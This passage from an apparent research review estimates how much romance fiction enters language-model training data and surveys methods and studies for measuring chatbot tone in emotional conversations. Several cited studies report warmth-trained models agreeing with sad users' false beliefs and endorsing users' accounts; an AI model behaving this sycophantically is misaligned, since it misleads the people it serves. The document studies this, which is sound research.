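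*HPLT v2* is a very large collection of web text, and its makers ran this classifier on all the text in languages it supports. *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (2025) reports the share of English documents in each register. *Register Always Matters* gives approximate token counts for a version with fewer cleaning steps, so the two columns below don't describe exactly the same text.

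| Main register | Share of English documents | Tokens (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| Informational description | 27.1% | 695 |
| Narrative | 18.1% | 545 |
| Informational persuasion | 10.8% | 421 |
| Opinion | 5.4% | 416 |
| Interactive discussion | 6.5% | 314 |
| Machine translated | 3.3% | 306 |
| How-to and instructions | 1.8% | 100 |
| Spoken | 0.2% | 32 |
| Lyrical | 0.5% | 20 |
| Several labels | 23.6% | not listed |
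| No label | 2.5% | not listed |

The narrative row consists mostly of news and blogs, so it doesn't show how much of a corpus is novels. In the original CORE study, general news made up 52.5 per cent of narrative pages, sports reports 16 per cent and personal blogs 11.3 per cent. Raters could choose "short story" or "novel", but they rarely did. Henriksson and colleagues used a scheme that omits the rarest and least clearly defined categories. Its only narrative subregisters are news reports, sports reports and narrative blogs, so a chapter of a romance novel can get only the general label "Narrative".

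Subtracting token counts in *Register Always Matters* doesn't give a reliable estimate of fiction. Taking the 404 billion tokens of news from the narrative total leaves 141 billion for all other narrative text, including fiction. But the same list gives 781 billion tokens for descriptions of things and people, and only 695 billion for informational description, the register that includes them. The rows must therefore follow different counting rules. Perhaps the figures for the main registers leave out hybrids. Until someone recounts the documents, 141 billion isn't a safe upper limit for fiction.

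The non-news text in the narrative register may still matter a good deal, since a model trained on news alone did much worse on benchmarks than one trained on the whole register. Another scheme, X-GENRE, has a "Prose/Lyrical" class, but a count of its pages could include a lot of text that isn't fiction. The class consists partly of CORE's leftover narrative pages, and Henriksson and colleagues argue that the language of these pages is closer to informational description.

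Corpus builders remove some emotional writing before anyone labels the text. The software that extracted the text for HPLT leaves out reader comments, which probably removes many ordinary expressions of sympathy and anger. A later cleaning step removes sites on a list of adult websites, probably including some erotic fiction. The successor collection, *HPLT 3.0* (2025), also has register labels, and anyone using them should check which pages its makers removed before labeling.

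### A separate category for creative writing

Wettig and colleagues built WebOrganizer, a scheme that separates fiction from news. It gives every page one of 24 topics and one of 24 formats. One format, "Creative Writing", covers short stories, chapters from novels, poems and song lyrics. A large language model, Llama 3.1 405B, labelled about 100,000 pages. The researchers used most of these to train small classifiers that could label a corpus of 200 billion tokens with less compute.

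Creative writing made up 1.9 per cent of that corpus. The researchers also calculated what two popular quality filters would keep. FineWeb-Edu selects pages that look educational, while DCLM-fasttext selects pages that resemble a reference collection of mostly GPT-4 conversations.

| Format | Before filtering | After FineWeb-Edu | After DCLM-fasttext |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creative writing | 1.9% | 1.3% | 5.4% |
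| Personal blog | 22.9% | 16.2% | 26.0% |
| Comment section or discussion forum | 8.3% | 4.4% | 12.4% |
| Question-and-answer forum | 0.8% | 1.2% | 2.6% |
| Knowledge article | 3.6% | 15.2% | 6.9% |

Two developers could start with the same web pages and end up with shares of creative writing that differ by a factor of four, without either deciding how much fiction to include. Before filtering, blogs and comment sections together have about 16 times as many tokens as creative writing. People are also likely to write there about recent personal losses, such as the death of a pet, so these genres could rival novels as a source of emotional language.

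WebOrganizer has no romance category, but its topics help a little. The instructions for its labelling model put a book excerpt about a first date under "Social Life" rather than "Literature". The overlap between creative writing and social life should therefore contain many love stories, along with stories about families and friends. Social life makes up 4.8 per cent of the corpus. If topic and format were independent, the overlap would be 0.09 per cent of all tokens, but the true share is almost certainly higher, because stories are about relationships more often than product pages are. Wettig and colleagues have released the labelled corpus, so a researcher can count the overlap and read a sample of it.

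Such a count needs a correction for errors. On pages where the large model was confident, the small format classifier agreed with it 92 per cent of the time, and 80.5 per cent of the time for the worst format. If t is the true share of creative writing, s the proportion of it that the classifier finds, and f the proportion of other text that it wrongly labels as creative, then the measured share q is

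q = s · t + f · (1 − t), so t = (q − f) / (s − f)

Suppose a classifier correctly labels 80 per cent of creative writing, and it labels 1.9 per cent of the corpus as creative writing. If it mislabels 0.5 per cent of other text as creative writing, the true share is about 1.8 per cent. If it mislabels 1 per cent, the true share is only about 1.1 per cent, and about half of the text labelled creative writing is something else. Small error rates on common genres can greatly distort the estimate for a rare one, so researchers have to measure how often the classifier mislabels other text, using a hand-labelled sample.

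The sample should be random positions in the token stream rather than random documents. A novel and a product page each count as one document, but the novel may contain several hundred times as many tokens. Sampling by position makes a document's chance of selection proportional to its length. If romance accounts for 0.5 per cent of tokens, 10,000 positions will yield about 50 passages of romance, and the estimated share will have a standard error of about 14 per cent of its value.

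### Calculating a genre's share of the training tokens

A training mixture usually has several sources, and developers often pass over some of them more than once. For source i, let Tᵢ be its size in tokens, rᵢ the number of times the model goes through it, and gᵢ the fraction of it that is romance. Then

romance share = Σ Tᵢ · rᵢ · gᵢ / Σ Tᵢ · rᵢ

In a mixture like BERT's, a quarter of the tokens come from BookCorpus and the rest from an encyclopedia with no romance in it. If romance makes up 26.1 per cent of the books, the usual figure, and the books are of equal length, then it makes up 0.25 × 0.261, or 6.5 per cent, of the mixture. That share rises to 10 per cent if romance makes up 40 per cent of the books, a figure that allows for cross-listed copies, and to 15 per cent at the upper limit of 61 per cent.

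Removing the duplicates shrinks the books to 65 per cent of their former size, which reduces their share of the mixture from 25 to about 18 per cent. But it also raises romance's share of the books to 40 per cent, so romance makes up 7.1 per cent of the mixture, slightly more than the first estimate. Making two passes over the deduplicated books, and one over the encyclopedia, raises this to 12 per cent.

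Romance is much scarcer in a web-scale corpus. Suppose a developer has 10 trillion tokens of web text, of which 1.9 per cent is creative writing, and a quarter of the creative writing is romance. The quarter is a guess, and it may be too high because creative writing here includes poems and lyrics. The developer may then add books. The reported total for BookCorpus is 985 million words, which is more than the surviving files contain. That total gives an average of about 89,000 words, or roughly 120,000 tokens, per book. The calculation below uses that length and assumes that 16 per cent of the added books are romance, as on Smashwords in 2021.

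| Invented mixture | Romance share of training tokens |
|---|---|
| Web text only | 0.48% |
| Web text with creative writing at 1.3%, as after FineWeb-Edu | 0.33% |
| Web text with creative writing at 5.4%, as after DCLM-fasttext | 1.35% |
| Unfiltered web text plus 200,000 books, one pass | 0.51% |
| Unfiltered web text plus 200,000 books, four passes | 0.62% |
| Unfiltered web text plus 5 million books, one pass | 1.35% |
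| Unfiltered web text plus 5 million books, four passes | 3.5% |

Adding 200,000 books makes hardly any difference on this scale. Adding several million matters more, especially if the developer repeats them, and the choice of filter matters too. The plausible range is about 0.3 to 3.5 per cent, and most of that uncertainty comes from decisions that only the developer knows about.

### What outsiders can learn about current models

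No developer of a leading commercial chatbot appears to have published a breakdown of its training data by genre. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) notes that outsiders typically don't know the details of training even for models whose weights anyone can download. By contrast, anyone can apply a classifier to the open corpora that Wettig and colleagues studied, or search them for particular phrases, but the results apply only to models trained on those corpora.

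Copyright disputes have revealed some sources. Several models trained on Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 books that circulated through file-sharing networks and has become a focus of lawsuits. Dozens of copyright suits over language models existed in the United States when Cooper and colleagues wrote. The central question in these cases is whether a company copied particular works, so they can establish that it had a collection of books. They are less likely to establish how many times the model went through the collection or what proportion of it was fiction, and the share calculation needs both.

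A model's output can also show that it trained on a particular book. Cooper and colleagues took passages of 100 tokens from a book, gave a model the first 50, and calculated the probability that it would produce the next 50 exactly. This is the product of the probabilities of each of the 50 tokens, so it is normally close to zero. Even at 90 per cent per token, it is only 0.5 per cent. They counted a passage as memorised if the probability was at least 0.1 per cent, which requires an average of about 87 per cent per token. They repeated the test every ten characters through the whole book.

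One study tested whether 14 open-weight models had memorised text from 200 books in Books3. Most of the models had not memorised most of the books, but Llama 3.1 70B had memorised *1984* and the first Harry Potter novel almost completely. A memorised passage is strong evidence that the model trained on it, although text from a famous book could have come from quotations elsewhere on the web. Failing to find memorised text means very little, because some of the models had certainly trained on Books3. A little-read romance novel could easily be in the corpus and leave no memorised passage.

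The test is also a poor way to measure a genre's share of the corpus. It detects verbatim memory, which varies greatly from book to book, so finding 50 memorised romance novels would not show whether the corpus contained 100 or 100,000. Cooper and colleagues applied it only to models that continue a text, not to chatbots. A researcher can therefore measure the tone of a closed chatbot's replies but can only guess at p(g), and a study that needs both has to use a model with a public corpus.

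## How to measure a chatbot's tone in emotional conversations

A chatbot's tone is much easier to observe than its training data, because anyone can send a message and read the reply. But a single exchange shows little, because the reply depends on the wording of the message, on instructions the user may never see, and on chance, and the reader has nothing to compare it with. A tone test has to control for these three factors and provide a comparison.

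### The messages

The test messages should cover grief, anger, distress and love, since a chatbot may be plain about one and overwrought about another. Each situation should appear at several intensities, such as "My dog died this morning" and "My dog died this morning and I can't stop crying", and in a neutral version, such as "My dog had her check-up this morning". A chatbot that answers the check-up message with "That's absolutely wonderful!" uses intensifiers even in neutral conversation, so its response to grief should be measured by how its replies to the grief messages differ from its reply to the neutral one.

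Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, added a sad, angry, happy or desperate remark before or after each of 1,664 test questions, which gave 13,312 matched messages. One fine-tuned Llama model's honesty score rose by 36.8 points when the remark followed the question, but by 12.0 when it came first. A tone test should therefore keep the order constant or vary it systematically. Very intense messages need separate treatment because they can trigger a safety response. An untuned Llama model sometimes answered emotional medical questions by referring the user to crisis support.

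Whether a user wants to vent or get advice also affects the reply. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna 2,991 Reddit posts, about half from forums for venting and half from forums for advice. They left out posts with words like "vent" or "advice", so the model had to infer the purpose from the content. Its replies to the venting posts were 0.58 standard deviations more comforting than its replies to the posts seeking advice.

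Suppose the bank has 75 messages for each emotion, and a chatbot answers each one five times in about 150 words. That gives 56,250 words per emotion. Replies to the same message resemble one another, though. If k is the number of replies per message and ρ the correlation between them, the variance grows by a factor of

1 + (k − 1) · ρ

With ρ = 0.3, the factor is 2.2, and the sample is equivalent to about 25,600 independent words. Detecting a rise in bodily signs of emotion from 5 to 7.5 per 1,000 words takes about 19,600, so the sample is large enough. Ten replies per message would double the number of replies but increase the effective sample by only 19 per cent.

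### The system prompt and later turns

A system prompt is a set of instructions the model receives before the user's message. Chi and colleagues tried three conditions: no system prompt, a prompt telling the model to act as a close friend, and one telling it to act as a licensed therapist. Both roles made replies more comforting than the default. But the friend agreed more with the user's account of events and offered fewer other ways of seeing them, while the therapist agreed less and offered more. In a study by Milička and colleagues, GPT-3.5 with ChatGPT's long system prompt wrote more like GPT-4 than like GPT-3.5 with a short prompt. Temperature, the setting that controls randomness, made no systematic difference.

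Researchers should therefore use the same system prompt for every model, publish it, and repeat part of the test with other wordings. When Nieth and colleagues tried other wordings, the models' scores changed but their ranking did not.

Many studies score only the first reply, although a grieving person often writes again. *HEART* (2026), a benchmark for emotional support, uses 300 multi-turn conversations. Every model and human writer continues the same conversations, so their replies can be compared. In 20 of them, the person seeking help resists it, so stock sympathy is likely to fail. Because the chatbot being tested didn't write the earlier supportive turns, the method can't show whether it grows more effusive in response to its own replies. To test that, researchers can script follow-ups that fit almost any answer, such as "I keep looking at her basket."

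### Which humans to compare with

Whether a chatbot rates above or below people can depend on which human replies it is compared with. *HEART* had judges compare replies in pairs and converted the outcomes into chess-style ratings. GPT-4o scored 1,496, slightly below the best human writer (1,510) but far above the human-written replies in the original dataset (1,343).

Wording varies between groups of human writers. In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026) used freelancers with a background in psychology and Reddit users whose comments had received the top rating. The freelancers shared a personal experience in 17.2 per cent of replies and the Reddit users in 68.2 per cent. Neither group is the correct baseline. A chatbot that stands in for a friend should probably be compared with friends, and a study can report more than one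 comparison.

Recent human replies may also be partly machine-written. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, had language models polish human-written texts, which reduced the variance in writing complexity by 21 to 50 per cent. Comparing chatbots with polished replies would make them look more typical of human writing than they are, so replies from before ChatGPT are a safer baseline.

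### Raters, feature counts and model judges

People are good at judging which of two replies to the same message is warmer. Shi and colleagues found that raters used the rating scale very differently but mostly ranked the replies in the same order. In *HEART*, people agreed with one another on 79.5 per cent of comparisons. Raters should not know who wrote a reply, since people rate the same text as less empathic when they believe an AI wrote it.

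Untrained raters are less reliable at judging what a reply does. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) reports that crowdworkers saw more empathy than experts did, with a median agreement of only 0.33 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Chi and colleagues looked for replies that endorsed the user's view of events or of other people. Lay raters noticed only 60 per cent of the cases that two clinically trained annotators had both identified, evidently because a warm manner makes agreement with the user harder to notice.

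Feature counts are quick and consistent, but they don't always show whose feeling a word describes. *When AI Says "I have been in similar situations"* (2026) compared AI replies to family caregivers with replies from other caregivers. Negative emotion words made up 3.8 per cent of the AI's words and 1.9 per cent of the humans', and anxiety words made up 1.7 and 0.4 per cent. The difference probably has more to do with the AI describing the caregiver's feelings ("it sounds like you're overwhelmed") than with the AI being more emotional, since chatbots restate a user's situation in almost every reply. Counting attributed feelings in a separate column, as in the melodrama list, would establish which explanation is right.

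Model judges can take context into account and read thousands of replies. In *HEART* they agreed with people 78.7 per cent of the time, almost as often as people agreed with one another. But agreement fell to 61.3 per cent on ambiguous pairs. When judges and people disagreed, the judges tended to prefer warm lines that would fit any conversation, such as "That sounds really tough." The judges agreed with each other about 86 per cent of the time, so they probably share some errors that adding more judges won't remove.

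Asking judges narrow questions helps. Chi and colleagues had two judges, neither of which had written the replies, decide whether each of nine behaviours was present and then rate its strength from 1 to 4. Researchers have also used judges to rate a single emotion on a scale, such as frustration in Google's Gemma models. To measure melodrama, researchers could ask a judge questions like "Does the writer claim a bodily sign of their own emotion?" and have people check a sample of the answers.

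### The log-probability difference

All these methods need a reply to score, and a base model may not write one. The log-probability difference avoids this problem because the researcher supplies the replies and measures how strongly the model expects each one. With r₁ as the melodramatic reply, r₂ as the plain one, m as the message and n as a reply's length in tokens, the length-corrected version is

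D = (1/n₁) · log p(r₁ | m) − (1/n₂) · log p(r₂ | m)

A positive D means that the melodramatic reply is more likely per token under the model. Here is the calculation of D for the two 40-word replies to the dog message, using invented figures and natural logarithms.

| | Tokens | Total log-probability | Per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melodramatic reply | 50 | −125 | −2.5 |
| Plain reply | 48 | −96 | −2.0 |
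| Difference | | −29 | **−0.5** |

The correction, which *CxMP* (2026) also uses to compare sentences, matters more when the replies differ in length. Suppose the plain reply is only "I'm sorry to hear that." Its seven tokens might total −7, making the uncorrected difference −118. The model would then appear strongly biased against melodrama, mainly because the melodramatic reply is seven times as long. The corrected difference is −1.5.

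*FreqBLiMP* (2026), a test of grammatical knowledge, warns that a sentence's probability also reflects how natural and how common its wording is, so a D of −0.5 doesn't show that the model's tone is plain. "Howling", for example, is a rare word in any context. The safest use of D is therefore to compare two models on the same replies. If a second model, trained on more romance, gives the melodramatic reply −115 and the plain reply −96, its D is −0.3, which is 0.2 per token higher than the first model's.

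Even this shift could mean either that the second model is more likely to produce melodrama in reply to bereaved people or that it is more likely to produce words like "howling" in any context. Researchers can check by scoring the same replies without the dog message. If the models still differ by 0.15, only 0.05 of the shift comes from the dog message.

The two replies also differ in content, because only the plain one offers practical help. A model that tends to give advice would get a low D regardless of how likely it is to use emotional language. Pairing the melodramatic reply with the sympathetic one reduces this problem, and a proper test would use a few hundred pairs that say the same thing in different tones. Base models also need a context, such as a forum thread or a labelled dialogue, and the choice may affect the result. Comparisons between a base model and a chatbot should use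 the same contexts for both.

D doesn't predict how often users will see melodrama. In the example, the second model is about 22,000 times as likely as the first to produce that exact melodramatic reply, but the probability is still about 1 in 10⁵⁰. If a model can chat, researchers should also sample its replies. If a developer hides the probabilities, researchers can only ask the model which reply is more likely, as *CxMP* did with GPT-5. That is a different measurement, as *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) argues.

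A related measure uses one fixed model to score any text. *HumT DumT* (Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky, 2025) uses GPT-2 to calculate how much more likely a text is after introductions such as "The friend said" or "The lover said" than after "The stranger said" or "The dictator said", and treats the log of this ratio as a warmth score. In a test by Shi and colleagues, this score matched people's choice of the more empathic of two replies in only 31 per cent of cases, compared with 78 per cent for GPT-4o and 80 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The score might also mislead in a study of romance fiction, because "The lover said" is a phrase from stories and could raise the score of any dialogue that sounds like a novel, whether or not it is warm.

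### What register studies find

Milička and colleagues built a benchmark of how well models can keep to a given style. It is based on AI-Brown, a corpus of English texts written by models. To create the corpus, they gave models the first 500 words of texts from a corpus of contemporary British writing and asked them to continue each one. They then used Biber's six dimensions to compare each continuation with what the human author wrote next. Human texts also change as they go on, so the researchers divided each model's average shift by the standard error of the difference between the two human halves.

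The researchers tested 16 models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and Llama. Most made the text less involved and more informational, and made its references more explicit, but kept about the same level of narrative. The base version of Llama 3.1 405B came closest to the human authors overall. Its instruction-tuned version failed completely on some texts.

The researchers also compared GPT-3.5's chat version with its completion mode, which continues a text. On the involved and narrative dimensions, the two versions differed mainly in fiction, including romance, and were about the same in press and academic writing. This suggests that chat training can affect fictional styles more than others. But the evidence is limited because the completion mode had also been through some reinforcement learning, so it wasn't a true base model.

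In an example closer to melodrama, GPT-4.5 continued a memoir about hope with "real, deep, soul-sustaining hope" that was "brave, grounding, life-giving". The human author's prose was much drier. Milička and colleagues chose the passage as an illustration, so it can't show how common such prose is.

Nieth and colleagues object that a 500-word sample already contains the style that the model is supposed to produce. In their framework, the prompt only describes a situation, such as who is talking and about what, and the model has to work out the appropriate language. They tested seven instruction-tuned open models on conversation, academic writing, instructions, stories and news, with 600 texts per register. To compare a model's texts with human ones on all 67 of Biber's features at once, they used a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy:

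MMD² = average k(human, human) + average k(model, model) − 2 · average k(human, model)

Here k measures how similar two texts are, from nearly 0 for very different feature counts to 1 for identical ones. If human and model texts are evenly mixed, the three averages cancel and the distance is about zero.

The distance between two samples of human texts was almost always below about 0.0025. Every model's distance from human texts was larger than this in every register, and conversation was among the hardest registers to imitate. In conversation, all seven models used less involved language than human speakers and more nouns formed from verbs or adjectives, such as "recovery" or "sadness". Showing a model up to three human examples usually helped only slightly.

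These chatbots therefore sound more like written prose than people do when they talk. They may still be emotional, because the involved dimension hardly measures emotional intensity. Neither study gave the models a message from somebody in distress, and both used models well behind the best ones of late 2026.

### The wording of chatbot sympathy

Gueorguieva and colleagues studied replies to people seeking support. They labeled the parts of each reply using a set of ten tactics, including expressing emotion, validating the user's feelings, paraphrasing, giving advice, asking questions and sharing a personal experience. They then looked for a sequence of tactics that described as many replies as possible. The sequence they found starts with an optional "I'm so sorry", followed by paraphrasing and validation, advice or information, reassurance, and then more advice. Shorter versions of the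 sequence also count as matches.

| Writers | Replies that match the template | Share of a matching reply it covers |
|---|---|---|
| *First study* | | |
| Freelancers with a psychology background | 40.3% | 81.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 83.2% | 84.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 85.1% | 89.5% |
| Qwen2.5 | 90.1% | 92.1% |
| *Second study* | | |
| Reddit users | 6.4% | 90.3% |
| GPT-4o | 68.9% | 87.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.9% | 91.3% |
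| Qwen3 32B | 59.9% | 81.1% |

The researchers built the template from the first study's replies, so the second study is a fairer test of it. In the second study, the template still fits most of the models' replies and very few of the Reddit users'. Part of that gap may arise because Reddit users tell their own stories, which the template doesn't include. In the first study, none of the three models claimed a personal experience, and they asked questions in at most 10.9 per cent of replies.

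The template covers only the order of tactics, so a chatbot could follow it perfectly in either plain or melodramatic language. A tone test therefore needs the feature counts too.

More recent models seem to have similar habits. *HEART*, which includes GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, also found that models followed a consistent template, while people had a wider emotional vocabulary and changed their tone more readily. In Chi and colleagues' study, three comforting behaviours each appeared in 80 to 93 per cent of GPT-5.6's replies, while intensifying the user's emotion belonged to a group of behaviours that each appeared in only 19 to 40 per cent. Two-thirds of the replies came from the friend and therapist prompts, so the figures don't describe the model's default tone.

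### Romance fiction, counselling or neither

The default tone in these studies is closer to counselling than to romance fiction. Counsellors are trained to reflect a client's feelings back (paraphrasing) and to treat them as understandable (validation), and the models use these two tactics most consistently. In the first study by Gueorguieva and colleagues, the frequencies of the ten tactics in the models' replies correlated at 0.94 to 0.98 with those in the psychology-trained freelancers' replies. The correlation between the two human groups was only 0.37.

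But the replies only partly resemble a counsellor's, since counsellors also ask questions. One sample reply, to someone whose anger over a video game had led to self-harm, opens with sympathy, much as a counsellor might, but then gives a numbered list of six strategies with bold headings, like a self-help article.

AI replies show little sign of romance fiction's influence. The caregiver study found that words for the body were slightly less common in AI replies (0.4 per cent) than in human ones (0.5 per cent), whereas romance novels mention the body often. This is weak evidence because caregivers have medical reasons to mention the body. The models also don't describe experiences of their own, while romantic heroes declare their feelings, but developers may have trained the models not to claim any experiences.

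None of these studies compared chatbot replies directly with romance novels or reported separate results for people in love, where the influence of romance would be easiest to see. Companion apps that offer romantic relationships could also sound very different. A direct test would take dialogue from romance novels, counselling transcripts, forum replies and self-help pages, and calculate the distance from each to a chatbot's replies. It should leave out the novels' narration because it is mostly in the third person.

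### What tone people want

People usually like these replies. Gueorguieva and colleagues' raters gave the models 4.14 to 4.20 for empathy and the freelancers 3.71. In *Empathy on Demand* (2026), 431 participants rated replies to people who had suffered verbal harassment. Models scored 5.25 for emotional validation, ordinary people 4.38 and experts 4.07. The experts may have limited their validation on purpose, because professional norms favour understanding and problem-solving over open validation.

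Other findings suggest that a chatbot can sound too human. Cheng and colleagues examined over 400,000 examples from datasets of user preferences and actual use, and found that people preferred replies that sounded less human. Some participants found phrases like "I can imagine that feeling" misleading from a machine. Most of these conversations were probably not about grief or love, so the preference may not hold for those subjects.

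*Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) compared replies ranging from critical to extremely flattering. Critical replies seemed the least warm, but more flattery did not steadily increase warmth. In conversations about conflict in personal relationships, however, the most flattering replies seemed warmer again. People writing about love may therefore welcome a tone that others would find excessive.

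A tone that people like can still do harm. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite the chatbot's replies in 1,617 conversations to sound warmer without changing the content. They fine-tuned five models on the rewritten conversations and tested them on trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

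Warmth training raised the error rate by 7.43 percentage points on average, and by 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness. Anger and happiness made no significant difference. When users stated a false belief, the warm models made 11 points more errors than the originals. For example, if a user who felt down said that the Earth is flat, a warm model might offer sympathy and agree. As a control, the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. Their error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, which suggests that warmth, rather than fine-tuning itself, caused the errors.

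Shi and colleagues dispute this. They fine-tuned three smaller models on a larger set of conversations from the same source, leaving the original replies unchanged. Accuracy often fell as much as it did with warm replies. On common misconceptions, for instance, Llama 3.1 8B lost 9 points either way. Fine-tuning alone can evidently make small models less accurate, and it may explain some of the errors that Ibrahim and colleagues attribute to warmth.

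The objection is weaker for false beliefs. On Shi and colleagues' test of agreement with users, the models resisted only about 4 to 6 per cent of the time before any fine-tuning, which left little room for warmth to make them worse. Shi and colleagues also didn't test whether sadness widens the gap between their warm models and the originals. The finding about sad users therefore still stands. But it concerns warmth, not melodrama, and nobody has shown that the two have the same effect.

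A tone test should therefore include some messages that express a mistaken belief, such as "My dog died because I forgot to say goodnight to her." Researchers can score how emotional the reply is separately from whether it agrees with the belief. For example, "Oh, my heart is shattered for you, but you did not cause this!" is melodramatic but correctly rejects the belief. "I'm sorry. That must be hard to live with" is restrained but doesn't correct the belief.

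## Training models with and without a genre

Even if a chatbot's replies resemble romance novels, the novels might not be the cause, since raters could have rewarded the same phrases during post-training. Comparing two existing chatbots doesn't help much, because they usually differ in size, training text and post-training. The strongest evidence comes from an ablation, in which researchers train models the same way except for one part of the data. If they train several models with romance novels and several without, and the two groups console people differently, the data must be responsible.

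Removing a genre from a corpus always changes something else. Suppose romance novels make up 10 billion of a corpus's 100 billion tokens. Without them, a model trains on only 90 billion tokens, so it also has less English to learn from. Adding 10 billion tokens of other text keeps the total at 100 billion, but the experiment then compares romance with its replacement. Romance would probably seem very emotional compared with encyclopedia articles, and much less so compared with posts from a bereavement forum.

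*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) trained versions of a small open model, OLMo-1B, with increasing amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum with a lot of abusive content, up to a quarter of the corpus. The amount of clean text stayed the same, so a loss of clean text couldn't explain any harm, but the models with more 4chan text were also trained on more text overall. The best-controlled study of fiction kept the total fixed, so the amount of other text changed with the amount of fiction.

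### Two BERT models, one with novels

In *Generative AI & Fictionality*, Roland and So (2026) trained two versions of BERT on 2 billion words each. The "Wiki Model" was trained only on Wikipedia. The "Full Model" was trained on 1.5 billion words of Wikipedia and 500 million words of novels, which they collected from Smashwords to recreate BookCorpus. Google trained the original BERT on roughly the same mixture.

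BERT predicts a hidden word from the words on both sides of it. For example, it might give high probabilities to "eyes" and "hands" in "She wiped her ___ and looked away". Roland and So hid words one at a time in passages that neither model had seen, and counted how often each model's top choice was correct.

| Test passages | Wiki Model | Full Model |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 65% | 63% |
| Novels | 54% | 66% |

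Replacing a quarter of the Wikipedia text with novels lowered the score on Wikipedia by 2 percentage points and raised the score on novels by 12. The gain on novels is about one bit per word, so the Full Model typically gave the correct word about twice the probability that the Wiki Model did.

The Full Model also did consistently better on about 30 words in the Wikipedia passages. Many were pronouns, such as "you", "she" and "them". Others were common in conversation or in descriptions of thought, such as "asks", "know", "want", "could" and "nothing". The list also included "eyes", "quite" and "really", and a few oddities like "scorer" and the euro sign. The Full Model did worse by comparison on first names, with "Michelle" and "Ronnie" among its five worst words.

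These words have more to do with conversation and storytelling than with melodrama. Only "quite" and "really" are intensifiers, and none are extreme emotion words. But a word like "agony" is rare in an encyclopedia, and a rare word is unlikely to pass a strict statistical test. The Full Model could have learned a great deal about agony from the novels without this test detecting it.

Roland and So generated sentences from the models by repeatedly hiding random words in a sentence and letting the model fill them in, until a new sentence emerged. They examined a sample of 50. The Wiki Model's sentences were about elections, nesting birds and chart positions. About half of the Full Model's sentences contained dialogue, including "when i die, you will be my wife", and another quarter described a character's thoughts or actions.

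Novels supplied a quarter of the Full Model's training words, but about three-quarters of the sentences it generated sounded like fiction. Sentence length could explain part of the gap. If sentences in novels are half as long as those in Wikipedia, novels supply 40 per cent of the training sentences. The sampling method may explain some of the rest, since it favours common words.

Finally, Roland and So looked for the passages in unseen novels where training on fiction had improved the predictions most. They took the top passage from each author until they had 50. Every passage involved more than one character, and nearly all came from a turning point or climax. In one, from the romance *The Courage to Love*, a man clenches his jaw at the hospital bed of the woman he loves, then asks what she wants for dinner.

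Roland and So's study doesn't establish that BERT learned high drama from novels. They define high stakes broadly, including sex scenes, violence, first meetings and the discovery of clues. They don't report how many randomly chosen passages would also qualify, and in popular fiction that could be most of them. The hospital scene also shows that high stakes don't require melodramatic language. Its wording is quite ordinary apart from one bodily sign of emotion, the clenched jaw.

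The accuracy figures are much stronger evidence than the close reading, because they come from millions of words and the 12-point gain is large. They show that training on novels changes which words a model predicts. All three hypotheses about tone are consistent with that, and differ only on what happens afterwards. These BERT models can't test those differences, because BERT is an old model that fills in blanks and nobody trained these versions to answer messages. The study also has no third model trained with, say, forum threads in place of the novels. Forum threads are full of "you", "know" and "really" too, so some of the improvement may come from conversational text in general rather than from fiction.

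### Training on a single register

*Register Always Matters* used a more recent kind of model and many more genres. It trained a separate 1.71-billion-parameter model for each register, on up to 100 billion tokens, and tested the models on nine multiple-choice benchmarks. The model trained on narrative text averaged 44.1 per cent, a little below the 45.7 per cent of a model trained on the full mixture. Forum discussions gave 43.1 per cent, news 41.8, and lyrics and poems 35.8.

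The narrative model did well on SIQA, a test of reasoning about social situations. A typical question might ask why someone hugged a friend after a funeral. The same model barely beat random guessing on ARC Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions.

The improvement on SIQA is weak evidence that stories teach a model about people. Most of the narrative register is news and blogs rather than novels. The improvement was also small, at about 3 percentage points over the whole of training, and a model trained on pages that mix instructions with information improved by about as much. Recipes and how-to guides are unlikely to teach social insight, so SIQA may partly measure general language ability.

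The study didn't measure tone. Training a model on a single register is also extreme, since a developer might only change the share of romance from 1 to 2 per cent. Some of the results for mixtures are closer to realistic decisions. Adding forum discussions to a mixture of five kinds of text lowered the average score from 47.2 to 46.4 per cent. A developer who relied on such scores might remove the pages where people console one another, without considering tone. But the study trained only one model per mixture, so a difference this small could be due to chance.

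### Fiction at the end of training

Norway's government asked for evidence on what copyrighted books contribute to language models, so it could consider paying their authors. In *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models*, de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues (2024) first trained a model with 7 billion parameters on text that excluded publishers' books and newspapers. They then trained nine copies of it for another 10,000 steps, each on a different collection, one of which was about 117,000 works of fiction.

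The fiction model had the lowest overall score of the nine, 1.4 per cent below the model it started from. The model trained on translated books was the only other one to score below that starting point. But the fiction model had the highest score of any model in the study on "variation and readability".

| Score | Starting model | After fiction | After nonfiction books |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total for nine skills | 414.0 | 408.2 | 427.4 |
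| Variation and readability | 59.7 | 64.3 | 60.1 |
| Norwegian language | 38.3 | 41.2 | 52.5 |
| Fairness and truthfulness | 53.5 | 48.0 | 56.5 |
| Reading comprehension | 38.0 | 33.7 | 31.8 |
| Summarisation | 32.5 | 28.4 | 29.5 |
| Translation | 41.6 | 37.3 | 38.9 |

The starting model isn't a good control for the effect of fiction. Scores for reading comprehension, summarisation and translation fell after training on nonfiction as well as fiction, so extra training on books of any kind is the likely cause. A tenth copy, trained for 10,000 more steps on the original mixture, would have tested this, but the researchers didn't include one.

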